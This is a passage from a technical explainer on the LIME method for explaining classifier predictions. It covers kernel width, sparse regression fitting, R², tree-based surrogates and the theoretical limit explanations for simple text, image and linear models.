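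Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, attribute the problem to ridge regression's penalty on large coefficients. When the weights are tiny, the squared gaps contribute almost nothing, so the penalty dominates and pushes the coefficients towards zero. The two accounts are compatible, because the samples' distance from the original is what makes the weights tiny.

S-LIME, the variant that Gaudel and colleagues propose, draws samples at the chosen scale and weights them all equally. For images, it fades each superpixel towards black by a random amount between 0 and σ instead of switching it off completely. As σ approaches zero, the coefficients approach the gradient of the classifier's output. This means S-LIME has the gradient's weakness too: a random forest's output doesn't respond to very small changes, so a very small σ gives zero for every part. There is no version for text,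 since a word can't be 10% absent. (GLIME, another variant, also moves the weight into the sampling.)

A simpler change would be to keep each superpixel with probability 0.9, so that about 6 out of 60 are off in each sample. But each superpixel would then be off in only about 100 of 1,000 samples instead of 500, leaving less evidence about what happens without it.

### How the width can change a coefficient's sign

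A made-up image with two superpixels, A and B, shows how the kernel width can decide whether a part appears to help or hurt. Suppose the classifier gives a class the following probabilities:

| A | B | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.5 |
| on | off | 0.6 |
| off | on | 0.7 |
| off | off | 0.2 |

Adding A lowers the probability by 0.2 if B is on and raises it by 0.4 if B is off. A linear model has only one coefficient for A, so it must combine the two effects. If the four images are equally common and the regression has no penalty, the coefficient for A is as follows.

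| Kernel width (ν) | Coefficient of A |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 |
| 1 | +0.06 |
| Very large | +0.10 |

A narrow kernel gives almost no weight to the image with both superpixels off, so the coefficient reflects A's effect in the nearly complete picture. A very wide kernel weights all four images equally and gives the average of −0.2 and +0.4, which is +0.1. Both signs correctly describe the classifier, but over different neighbourhoods.

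Mardaoui and Garreau found the same kind of reversal in a real text explanation. The coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes the default. In a long text, copies missing more than half their words have about 18% of the total weight at a width of 0.25, but about 0.3% at 0.1. A word's coefficient could therefore change sign if the word lowers the probability in a nearly complete text and raises it in a fragment. A user who sees only the default explanation cannot tell that the result depends on the width.

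The width is also easy to set wrongly. According to the LIME package's documentation, the default is 25 for text and 0.25 for images. These are equivalent because the text code multiplies distances by 100 before applying the formula. If the width is set to 0.25 for a 60-word text, a copy with one word missing gets a weight of only 0.004. Using 25 for an image effectively turns off the weighting, because every sample gets a weight of more than 0.999.

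### Attempts to choose the width

Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose the width and considered the default unsatisfactory in many respects. *BayLIME* (2020) says the best available strategy is to try several settings and check whether the explanations make sense, but warns that this invites bias. That risk is serious for a method meant to expose a classifier's mistakes, because a user who rejects every width that produces an odd explanation may reject the one that reveals a mistake.

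More recent work has not settled how to choose the kernel width. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that narrower kernels recovered the known structure of a simulated data set more clearly, but notes that there is no widely accepted criterion for real data, where the structure is unknown. *Green LIME* (2025) offers the rule of thumb that a highly nonlinear classifier needs a small width, but LIME treats the classifier as unknown, so a user may not be able to tell how nonlinear it is.

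Visani and colleagues found that as the kernel widened, the linear model fitted the classifier less well but its coefficients varied less between runs. Their method, OptiLIME, lets the user set a minimum quality of fit, measured by R², and searches for the widest kernel that meets it. That kernel should give the most stable explanation at that quality of fit. They demonstrated OptiLIME on an artificial curve and on a model that predicts the risk of death from the health records of 14,407 people. With a target R² of 0.9, two people from the health data needed different widths, which suggests that a single default can't suit every input.

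The method still depends on an arbitrary number, although a required R² is easier to understand than a kernel width. The required R² may also be unreachable. In Telnoff and colleagues' tests on scanned documents, the best of the four segmentations compared above reached only 0.56. Visani and colleagues worked only with tables, where samples can lie very close to the original. When coin flips decide which of an image's 60 superpixels to keep, narrowing the kernel doesn't create the nearby samples needed for a better local fit.

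### Whether "local" is the right word

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate locality with a drawing of a curved boundary between two classes. The input lies near the boundary, samples surround it at various distances, and a straight line follows the boundary near the input. The weights give the nearby samples more influence on the line, which works only because some samples fall close to the input.

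Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on tabular data in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*. They first trained a random forest on an artificial data set with two crescent-shaped classes. LIME's lines for three widely separated points had similar slopes that followed the overall division between the classes, even though the nearest stretch of boundary ran in a different direction at each point. Narrowing the kernel helped, but not enough to make the lines match the nearby boundary.

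Their alternative looks for the nearest point that the classifier assigns to the other class, samples evenly around that point, and fits a linear model there. They compared it with default LIME and with LIME at a width tuned for each data set. The score measures how well the linear model separates the classifier's predicted classes near the input (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

| Data | Default LIME | LIME, tuned width | Sampling at the boundary |
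|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial crescents | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Popularity of online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width helped little on the four real data sets, so where the samples come from matters more than how LIME weights them. But the score rewards finding the boundary between classes, which favours the new method because it trains on samples from that boundary. LIME estimates what affects the probability around the input, not what would change the decision. When the classifier is very confident about an input, the nearest boundary may be far away, and an explanation centred there would be no more local than LIME's.

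The criticism also applies only partly to text and images. For tables, LIME by default draws samples from the range of the whole training set, whatever the input. For a text or photograph, it makes every sample by keeping parts of the original and replacing the rest. Such explanations are local in that they concern one particular input, but for images they do not describe small changes to it.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) calls "local" a loose term, because its meaning depends on the distance measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) goes further and treats locality as an assumption about which altered inputs should stand in for the alternatives to the original. On this view, different kernels answer different questions. (One particular kernel even turns the coefficients into Shapley values.)

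A very small neighbourhood can hide the importance of some parts of the input. If a photograph contains two dogs, covering one of them may leave the probability of "dog" unchanged. An explanation based on almost intact copies would then give both dogs a coefficient near zero, just as removing one value at a time hides the importance of both values in "1 OR 1". Samples with many parts missing can show that either dog is enough, but a larger neighbourhood also makes the explanation rely more on heavily damaged pictures.

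LIME's error also has sources other than locality. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), LIME's error was about 1.2 to 1.6 times that of two rival linear methods at every degree of locality, even when the neighbourhood covered the entire space. On most of the data sets, error fell as the neighbourhood shrank. The exception was COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records, where the model seemed to have little local structure.

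Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list 48 variants of LIME and related methods in *Which LIME should I trust?*, and classify 11 of them as addressing locality. They found no public code for about half the work they reviewed, and many papers compared a new variant only with standard LIME, so there is little evidence about which definition of the neighbourhood works best. Until there is more, it is safest to report the width and sampling rule with the explanation, and to check whether the main coefficients keep their signs at other widths.

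### The number of queries

This check requires no new queries to the classifier, because LIME draws its samples without reference to the width. A user can store the classifier's outputs and repeat the regression at several widths. OptiLIME's search on the artificial curve used 60 widths, which would take 300,000 queries if each run drew 5,000 new samples, but only 5,000 if all the runs shared one set. Sharing samples would not, however, show how much the explanation varies from one set to another.

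By default, the package uses 5,000 samples for a text and 1,000 for an image, including the original. The classifier returns the probabilities of all classes at once, so the same queries can be used to explain every class. For an image, the package explains the five most likely classes by default.

An image with 60 superpixels has 2⁶⁰ presence vectors, or about a billion billion, so 1,000 samples cover only a tiny fraction of them. With 10 superpixels there are only 1,024, so LIME could test every one with about as much computation as a default run.

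For short texts, many of the queries are redundant. The sentence "not bad at first, but bad later" has six distinct words, so there are 64 possible presence vectors, but the package sends 5,000 texts to the classifier. About 833 of them have no words left, only spaces and a comma. Each has a weight of about 0.0003, so their combined weight is less than that of the original sentence. Storing the output for each distinct text would give the same result with 64 queries, if the classifier always gives the same output for the same text.

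In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed ten minutes to explain one Inception prediction, which reflects the hardware and software of the time. The package's developers considered image explanations too slow and listed speeding them up as a planned improvement. In 2026, Lindl and colleagues reported a time of 4.4 seconds for standard LIME.

Long texts can still take a lot of computation to explain. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) used LIME on pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With the default 5,000 samples, the explanation of the same report changed from run to run. After repeated trials on hundreds of reports, the researchers settled on 50,000 samples, which increased the time for each explanation from a few seconds to a few minutes.

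## Fitting the sparse linear model and reading its coefficients

After sampling, LIME has a table with one row for each perturbed sample, holding its presence vector, the classifier's probability and the proximity weight. The regression turns this table into an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues write the surrogate model as g(z) = w · z, which adds up the coefficients of the parts that are on. This formula has no intercept, so it must return zero when every part is off. If a classifier returned 0.9 for every input, the formula would give positive coefficients to parts that do nothing. The package avoids this by fitting an intercept, β₀:

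g(z) = β₀ + β₁z₁ + … + β_K z_K

### Solving for the coefficients

Suppose the K parts are already known. The best coefficients minimise the weighted sum of squared gaps between the classifier's outputs and the surrogate's. At the minimum, a small change to any coefficient leaves the sum flat, which gives K + 1 linear equations for the K + 1 unknowns. Their solution is

β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

The symbols have the following meanings:

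- β is the list of answers, with the intercept first and then one coefficient per part.
- Z is a table with N rows, one for each sample. Its first column contains only ones and belongs to the intercept. The other K columns hold the presence vectors.
- W is an N × N table with the proximity weights on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.
- y is the list of the N probabilities from the classifier.
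- ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a table, and ⁻¹ is the matrix inverse, which does the job of division.

For each part, ZᵀWy contains the weighted total of the probabilities over the samples that include it. For each pair of parts, ZᵀWZ contains the total weight of the samples that include both. Multiplying ZᵀWy by the inverse of ZᵀWZ separates the effect of one part from the effects of the parts that tend to appear with it. If two parts were always included or removed together, the inverse would not exist, because any division of their joint effect would fit equally well.

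### Choosing the K parts

Choosing which K parts to include is harder. An exact answer requires comparing the best fit for every possible set of K parts. A text with 60 distinct words has about 50 million sets of six words and 75 billion sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues call the exact problem intractable, and in general it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. But a computer can solve small cases by trying every set, such as the 210 sets of six in an image with ten superpixels.

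Their approximation, K-Lasso, has two stages. The first uses Lasso, which adds a penalty to the loss:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + λ · Σ |β_j|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is very large, every coefficient is zero. As λ falls, parts enter the model, usually one at a time, starting with those that improve the fit most. The Lasso path is the record of the coefficients at every value of λ. K-Lasso follows this path until K parts have non-zero coefficients.

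Lasso produces exact zeros because its penalty grows at the same rate however small a coefficient is. A part stays out of the model unless including it reduces the squared gaps faster than it adds to the penalty. A penalty on squared coefficients barely grows near zero, so few coefficients reach exactly zero.

The penalty also makes the coefficients of the chosen parts too small. The second stage therefore keeps only Lasso's choice of parts and refits their coefficients by weighted least squares, using the closed form above.

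### What the package does instead

According to the LIME package's documentation, K-Lasso's selection step is available as an option, but the default method depends on K. When K is six or less, the package uses forward selection. It fits a regression on each part alone, keeps the part that gives the best fit, then tries adding each of the others, and continues until it has K parts. Choosing six words out of 60 this way takes 60 + 59 + 58 + 57 + 56 + 55 = 345 regressions. Forward selection never drops a part it has chosen, so it can miss the best set of K parts.

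When a user requests more than six parts, the package fits a single regression on all the parts and keeps the K parts with the largest coefficients in absolute value, where K is the number requested. The default for text is ten words, so most users get this rule unless they ask for six or fewer. Because the method changes between six and seven words, a six-word list may not match the first six words of a seven-word list.

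The package then fits the chosen parts by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + λ · Σ β_j²

with λ = 1 and no penalty on the intercept. In the closed form, this adds 1 to each diagonal entry of ZᵀWZ except the intercept's, which guarantees that the inverse exists. In a default run on an image, the penalty shrinks the coefficients by only about 1%, because the samples' total weight is several hundred. It matters much more when the weights are tiny, as with a very narrow kernel.

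For images, the sparsity limit has no practical effect on the fit because the default K is 100,000, far more than the number of superpixels. Every superpixel gets a coefficient, and the user chooses how many to display. By default, the package marks only the five regions with the largest positive coefficients, but the user can choose to mark negative regions instead, or both kinds. The markings don't show the size of a coefficient, so a region with a coefficient of 0.4 looks the same as one with 0.01 unless the user sets a minimum for marking.

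For text, limiting the number of words in the regression affects the fit. The words of a text tend to be kept or removed together in the perturbed samples, so the coefficients of the words in the regression include part of the effect of any word left out. Suppose a classifier adds up the effects of 60 distinct words, and LIME shows six of them. At the default width, each of the six coefficients includes about a tenth of the combined effect of the other 54 words. If those 54 words together raise the probability by 0.3, each displayed coefficient is about 0.03 too high. This barely matters for a word with a coefficient of 0.2, but it could make a word with no effect appear to raise the probability slightly.

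### A worked example with two words

A made-up spam filter returns 1 if a text contains both "free" and "prize", and 0 otherwise. The text is "free prize", so there are four possible samples. The table gives each sample's default proximity weight and the outputs of two surrogate models. The weight for the empty text assumes a distance of 1 from the original. Both models are fitted without a ridge penalty, using each sample once.

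| Sample | Filter's output | Default weight | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, default weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free prize | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| free | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| prize | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0.0003 | −0.25 | −1.00 |

With equal weights, the closed form amounts to three equations:

4β₀ + 2β₁ + 2β₂ = 1

2β₀ + 2β₁ + β₂ = 1

2β₀ + β₁ + 2β₂ = 1

The 4 is the number of samples, each 2 counts the samples that contain a given word, and the 1 multiplying β₂ in the second equation and β₁ in the third counts the samples that contain both. The solution is β₀ = −0.25 and β₁ = β₂ = 0.5. Each word gets 0.5 because the filter's average output is 0.5 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. (Without an intercept, as in the 2016 formula, each coefficient would be 1/3.)

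The quality of the fit is

R² = 1 − Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ π(z) · (f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average of the classifier's outputs. The surrogate misses every output by 0.25, so the top sum is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The outputs vary around their average of 0.25, which makes the bottom sum 0.75. R² is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.75 = 2/3.

With the default weights, the coefficients are 0.999 each and the intercept is −0.998. The empty text has so little weight that it barely affects the fit, which leaves three samples and three unknowns. A linear model matches these three samples exactly when β₀ + β₁ = 0, β₀ + β₂ = 0 and β₀ + β₁ + β₂ = 1, which gives coefficients of 1 and an intercept of −1. R² is now 0.999, although the surrogate returns about −1 for the empty text, an impossible probability.

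Neither fit can show that the filter requires both words together. This requirement is an interaction, meaning the effect of one word depends on the other, and a model with one coefficient per word cannot represent it. Two other filters illustrate this. One returns 1 if either word is present, and the other adds 0.5 for each word present. With equal weights, the results are as follows.

| Filter | Coefficient of each word | Intercept | R² |
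|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both words | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.67 |
| Needs either word | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Adds 0.5 per word | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

All three filters get the same list of words and coefficients. R² distinguishes the third filter from the other two, but only the intercept, which the list omits, distinguishes "both" from "either". The default weights separate these two filters because "either" gets coefficients of about 0.001. But the explanation then fails to show that the prediction depends entirely on the two words.

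A default run of the package on this text would give different numbers again. It uses the original once, along with about 2,500 texts of one word and 2,500 empty texts. The empty texts have a combined weight of about 0.84, nearly as much as the original, so they now affect the fit. The ridge penalty of 1 is also large compared with the weight of the only sample that has an output of 1. Together, the empty texts and the penalty reduce each coefficient to about 0.26. The problem is smaller for longer texts, because many of the thousands of samples are missing only other words and still contain both "free" and "prize".

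### Reading an explanation

The package returns a list of parts and their coefficients, sorted by the coefficients' absolute value. The coefficients are in units of probability, so 0.14 means 14 percentage points.

In the newsgroup example from the developers' 2016 post, *LIME*, the classifier gave a document a 0.57 probability of atheism. Subtracting the coefficients of "Host" and "NNTP" (0.14 and 0.12) correctly predicted that deleting both words would lower this probability to 0.31. With only two classes, the coefficients for the other class are the same size but have opposite signs, so deleting the words should raise the probability of Christianity from 0.43 to 0.69.

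The subtraction is reliable only if the surrogate is accurate for the original text. The package therefore also returns the surrogate's prediction for the unaltered input, so the user can compare it with the classifier's. In the default run on "free prize", the surrogate returns about 0.26 and the filter returns 1, which is a clear sign that the coefficients are a poor guide to the filter's behaviour.

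Even when those two numbers agree, a coefficient is an average over many altered copies, so it may differ from the effect of removing the part from the complete input. Adding coefficients is riskier still, as Sokol and Flach found with their photograph of a dog in the snow. Two regions had coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3, which suggests that showing the second region along with the first would raise the probability by 30 percentage points. It rose by only 4 points, from 77% with one region visible to 81% with both. Either region was probably enough for the network to recognise the dog, much like the filter that needs only one of two words.

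Running the classifier again without the parts in question takes only one query and tests the exact combination the user cares about.

#### The guitar and the Labrador

Ribeiro and colleagues explained a photograph for which Inception's three most likely labels were "electric guitar" (0.32), "acoustic guitar" (0.24) and "Labrador" (0.21). They fitted a separate surrogate for each label, with K = 10, and greyed out every superpixel without a positive coefficient. The guitar in the picture is acoustic, so the top label is wrong. The explanation of "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, and the developers point out in their post that the two kinds of guitar have very similar fretboards. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this should increase a user's trust in the network, because its mistake is reasonable.

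A fretboard is evidence for either kind of guitar, so it can explain why the network recognised a guitar but not why it gave "electric" a probability 0.08 higher than "acoustic". If the surrogates for the two labels use the same superpixels, subtracting one set of coefficients from the other shows how each region contributes to that difference. Pictures of the positive regions don't show this, because a region can have a positive coefficient for both labels and still favour one of them.

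Explaining each label separately also makes the results harder to combine. Inception's probabilities add up to 1, so a region that raises the probability of "Labrador" must lower the others by the same total. When each surrogate is limited to ten regions, that region may appear in one label's explanation but not in another's. Sokol and Flach warn that explanations of several classes can present competing or contradictory evidence.

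### What R² measures

The package returns an R², which is the share of the weighted variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. An R² of 0 means the surrogate does no better than a constant, and R² can be negative on samples not used in the fit.

A low R² can have several causes. The parts may interact, as "free" and "prize" do. The classifier's output may stay at 0.9 until enough evidence is removed, then drop sharply. Or the explanation may include too few parts. The user can test for this by fitting the same samples again with more parts, which needs no new queries to the classifier. If R² rises substantially, K was too small. If it stays low even with every part included, no set of separate contributions describes the classifier well in that neighbourhood, and the coefficients deserve little trust.

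R² also depends on how much the outputs vary. If every altered copy of a text gets a probability between 0.98 and 0.99, the surrogate may have a low R² even though its error is less than 0.01. Such an explanation means that nothing in the text matters much within the neighbourhood. A user who looks only at R² could dismiss it as unfaithful, and one who looks only at the ranking could think the top word is important.

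A high R² can also mislead. In the two-word example, it rose from 0.67 to 0.999 only because the weights gave the badly fitted sample almost no influence. The package also calculates R² on the same samples used for the fit, which inflates the score of a surrogate with many coefficients and few samples. And R² measures how well the surrogate matches the outputs on altered inputs, not whether those inputs were sensible ones to test.

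### Using trees instead of linear models

A regression can represent an interaction if it has an extra column for the pair. With a column that is 1 only when "free" and "prize" are both present, the regression describes the filter exactly, using a coefficient of 1 for the pair and zero for everything else. But 60 parts form 1,770 pairs, more than the 1,000 samples in a default image run, and the reader would have to interpret pairs as well as single words.

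Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using the measured quality of fit to choose among several types of surrogate. Decision trees are the most common alternative to linear models. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and each path ends in a leaf with a prediction. A tree can represent the spam filter with only two tests, one for "free" and, if it is present, one for "prize". Trees are much worse at representing sums. If ten words each add a different amount to a probability, a linear model needs ten coefficients and an intercept, while an exact tree needs a leaf for each of the 1,024 combinations.

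Sokol and Flach's method, LIMEtree, fits a single tree for several classes at once. Each leaf contains a probability for every class, so the explanations of different classes come from the same model and can't contradict each other. The user can read off the rule that leads to a prediction, or look for the smallest change that leads to a different one. One variant replaces the prediction in each leaf with the classifier's output for the most complete image that reaches that leaf, which makes the rule exact for that image.

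In later tests on images and tables, LIMEtree matched the classifier more closely than LIME did, even with no limit on the number of LIME's coefficients. To do so, it needed a tree depth of about two-thirds the number of parts. For an image with 12 parts, that means a tree up to eight questions deep with as many as 256 leaves, compared with 12 coefficients and an intercept for LIME. A tree with a leaf for each of the 4,096 presence vectors would match the classifier perfectly, but it would only list the classifier's output for each vector.

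In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) tried a more flexible kind of tree. Their method fits an ordinary decision tree to the perturbed samples, rewrites it as a small neural network, and trains the network to reduce the same weighted squared loss. The network replaces each sharp split with a gradual one, so the prediction for a person just under an age threshold blends both branches. They compared linear, tree and neural-tree surrogates on eight tabular data sets, using a neural network with four hidden layers as the black box. The average R² was as follows.

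| Data set | Linear | Tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Iris flowers | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| California house prices | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames house prices | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The neural tree was best on seven of the eight data sets, and on California house prices it improved the fit from nearly useless to very good. The linear model was clearly best on Ames house prices and also beat the ordinary tree on the diabetes data, probably because the network's output in those neighbourhoods was close to a sum of separate effects, which trees represent badly. Since no type of surrogate was best on every data set, it is worth comparing several on the same samples.

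The neural tree takes more computation than the linear model, and its explanations vary more between runs. On the handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations was 0.82 for the tree and 0.98 for the linear model, where 1 means identical proportions. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that this variation could increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. This is a weak defence, because a user who runs the method once can't tell whether they got a good explanation.

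It is also unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to text and images, which Bouyahia and Kalogeratos leave for future work. Gradual splits help with quantities such as age or income, but a word in a presence vector is either present or absent. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also measure stability on a list that gives one number per feature, while their R² is for the whole tree's predictions. A user who sees only the list still can't tell whether two features act together, even if the tree fits well.

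## What the coefficients converge to for known models

A simple enough model has a correct explanation to compare LIME's coefficients with, unlike a real classifier. For example, if a model returns 1 when a text contains "refund" and 0 otherwise, "refund" should get a coefficient of 1 and every other word should get 0.

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves results about LIME for tabular data when the model being explained is known. Mardaoui and Garreau extended this work to text, and Garreau and Mardaoui extended it to images. All three papers calculate the limit explanation, which is the set of coefficients LIME would return with an unlimited number of samples. This removes the random variation between runs.

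### Calculating the limit

The regression's closed form is β = (ZᵀWZ)⁻¹ ZᵀWy. Dividing both ZᵀWZ and ZᵀWy by the number of samples leaves β unchanged but turns their entries from totals into averages. As the number of samples grows, these averages settle at fixed values. If Σ and Γ stand for the two tables of fixed values, the limit explanation is

β = Σ⁻¹Γ

(Σ is the name of a table here, not a summation sign.)

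Σ doesn't depend on the classifier. It contains only three different numbers, because LIME's sampling and weighting treat all the words of a text, or all the superpixels of an image, in the same way:

- α₀ is the average proximity weight of a sample.
- α₁ is the same average, but with the weight set to zero for samples that lack a given part.
- α₂ is the average with the weight set to zero for samples that lack either of two given parts.

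With three parts, Σ is the following table.

| | Intercept | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | α₀ | α₁ | α₁ | α₁ |
| Part 1 | α₁ | α₁ | α₂ | α₂ |
| Part 2 | α₁ | α₂ | α₁ | α₂ |
| Part 3 | α₁ | α₂ | α₂ | α₁ |

The inverse of such a regular table has the same pattern, so a single formula covers any number of parts. Multiplying the inverse by Γ gives the coefficient of part j:

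β_j = A · E[π f] + B · E[π z_j f] + C · (the sum of E[π z_k f] over all other parts k)

E[…] is the average over LIME's random samples, π is the proximity weight, and z_j is 1 if the sample contains part j. The numbers A, B and C depend on the number of parts, the sampling rule and the kernel width, but not on the classifier.

The formula becomes much simpler for an image with a very wide kernel. Every weight is then 1, and coin flips give α₀ = 1, α₁ = 1/2 and α₂ = 1/4. This makes A = −2, B = 4 and C = 0, and the coefficient is

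β_j = 2 · (E[f | part j on] − E[f])

Since each superpixel is on in half the samples, its coefficient converges to the average output with the superpixel on minus the average output with it off. A coefficient of 0.3 therefore means that showing the superpixel raises the probability by 30 percentage points on average over all combinations of the other superpixels.

The comparison is different for text because samples that keep one word tend to keep many others. For a long text and a wide kernel, a word's coefficient is about three times the difference between the average output over samples that contain the word and the typical average over samples that contain some other word.

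The derivation leaves out the selection of K parts, which matches the package's default for images but not for text. It also ignores the ridge penalty, which matters little unless the kernel is very narrow. A real run comes close to the limit only with enough samples, and the required number grows with the number of parts.

### Explanations of sums

The classifier's output enters the formula only through averages, so if a model is the sum of two smaller models, its limit explanation is the sum of theirs. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations. Mardaoui and Garreau checked this additivity on a sum of two random forests, and it held except for sampling noise.

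Additivity also breaks complicated rules into simple ones. One of their examples is a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With z₁, z₂ and z₃ recording the presence of the three words, the model is

f = z₁ + z₂z₃ − z₁z₂z₃

Each term is a rule that requires every word in a certain set to be present. The limit explanation for this kind of rule is therefore enough to explain any decision tree that tests for the presence of words.

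The property covers only models whose output is the sum of smaller models' outputs. Logistic regression, a standard text classifier, adds up scores for the words and then passes the total through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Mardaoui and Garreau include generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression, among the models that additivity helps to explain. For logistic regression, additivity holds for the score before the curve but not for the probability that LIME normally explains. Most neural networks end with a similar curve. Selecting K words can also break additivity, because LIME may select different words for the two smaller models.

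### Rules that need several parts

Garreau and Mardaoui studied a detector that returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold, and 0 otherwise. They assumed that the detector finds the shape in the original image and that LIME replaces superpixels with black. If the shape lies within one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0, whatever the kernel width.

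If the shape covers p superpixels, each of them gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(p−1) with a wide kernel. This follows from the formula above. When one of the p superpixels is off, the detector always returns 0. When it is on, the detector returns 1 only if the other p − 1 are on too, which has probability 1/2^(p−1). Garreau and Mardaoui confirmed the pattern with repeated runs of 1,000 samples each on a handwritten digit.

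The equivalent for text is a rule that returns 1 only if p particular words are all present. With a wide kernel, the coefficient of each of these words exceeds that of any other word by

6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2))

The other words have coefficients near zero in a long text. The table compares the two results.

| Parts needed (p) | Coefficient of each superpixel | Coefficient of each word |
|---|---|---|
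| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

Both columns describe the same kind of rule, with the same regression and equal weights for all samples, but the sampling method differs. From p = 3 onwards, words get higher coefficients than superpixels because LIME's text samples include more nearly complete copies, in which all the required words remain.

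The weighting also affects texts and images differently. At the default width, it barely changes the coefficients for p = 2 and p = 3 in an image with 60 superpixels, where they are about 0.51 and 0.26. In a long text, it raises them to about 0.63 and 0.43. A coefficient of 0.4 in a text is therefore not comparable to a coefficient of 0.4 in an image, even if the two classifiers follow rules of the same form.

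These results support LIME in that it finds the right parts and gives the others coefficients near zero. The size of the coefficients is harder to justify. In every row of the table, switching off any one of the required parts lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the coefficient shrinks as p grows. Garreau and Mardaoui describe the importance as evenly divided among the superpixels, but the equal shares don't add up to a fixed total. The coefficients sum to 1 for two superpixels and only 0.02 for ten. An object that covers many superpixels can therefore look unimportant beside a small one. Finer segmentation shrinks the coefficients further, and a segment boundary that cuts off even a few pixels of the shape is enough to halve them.

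For the "food" model, adding and subtracting the values for one, two and three words gives "food" a coefficient of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and "about" and "everything" 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, and the coefficients matched their exact formula for that width. "Food", which the tree tests first, got the largest coefficient.

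### Linear models

A linear classifier might seem the easiest case, because it already has a coefficient for each feature. However, text classifiers often work on TF-IDF values instead of recording only whether a word is present. TF-IDF stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives a high value to a word that is frequent in the text but rare in the collection of documents, and the version that Mardaoui and Garreau analysed has three steps:

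1. Count how often the word occurs in the text.
2. Multiply the count by log((1 + documents in the collection) / (1 + documents containing the word)) + 1. This factor is 1 for a word that occurs in every document and about 5.6 for one that occurs in 9 out of 999.
3. Divide all the values by the same number, so that their squares add up to 1.

The third step complicates the explanation. When LIME deletes some words, the values of the remaining words rise to keep the sum of squares at 1. If a word survives, the samples are missing on average about a third of the sum of squares. The surviving word's value is then about 1/√(1 − 1/3) ≈ 1.22 times as large as in the full text. When two given words both survive, the missing share is about a quarter and the factor is about 1.15. Combining these in the formula for text gives 3 × 1.22 − 2 × 1.15 ≈ 1.36, so the limit explanation is

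β_j ≈ 1.36 × (the model's coefficient for word j) × (the word's TF-IDF value)

This result assumes a wide kernel and a text in which no single word dominates. In 100 runs on a text with 29 distinct words, it also matched LIME's output well at the default kernel width.

The constant is the same for every word, so LIME ranks the words by their actual contributions to the linear score, but it overstates their size by about a third. In a long text, deleting one word barely changes the values of the others, so the score falls by roughly that word's contribution. Using LIME's coefficient to predict the fall would therefore overestimate it.

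For a linear model of an image, the coefficient of a superpixel is

β_j = the sum, over its pixels, of (the model's coefficient) × (pixel value − replacement value)

This result is exact at every kernel width. Covering a superpixel changes a linear model's output by the same amount no matter which others are covered, so the surrogate fits every sample perfectly.

The formula also shows that a patch's LIME coefficient depends on the replacement colour. Suppose a patch has two pixels with brightness 0.9 and 0.5, and the model adds up brightness, so its coefficient for each pixel is 1. If the replacement is black, the patch's LIME coefficient is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. If the replacement is the patch's mean colour, 0.7, the coefficient is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, even though the patch is not uniform. LIME uses the mean colour by default, which removes any effect that depends only on a patch's average colour,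 and the model in this example has no other effect.

Using black as the replacement color can also hide a region that matters to the model. In an experiment on a handwritten digit, Garreau and Mardaoui used a model whose largest coefficients were in the lower right corner. The superpixel there was already black, so replacing it with black changed nothing, and LIME gave it a coefficient of zero. That was correct for this image, where the corner contributed nothing to the output, but it didn't show that the model would respond strongly to a bright pixel there.

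### How a feature can vanish in a table

The earliest of the three papers found a more serious problem, but it applies to tables. LIME divides each column into ranges, by default four that each contain the same number of training rows. The presence vector records only whether each of a sample's values falls in the same range as the original value. The paper's version of LIME draws samples from a normal distribution and weights them by their distance from the original values, whereas the package weights them by the distance between presence vectors.

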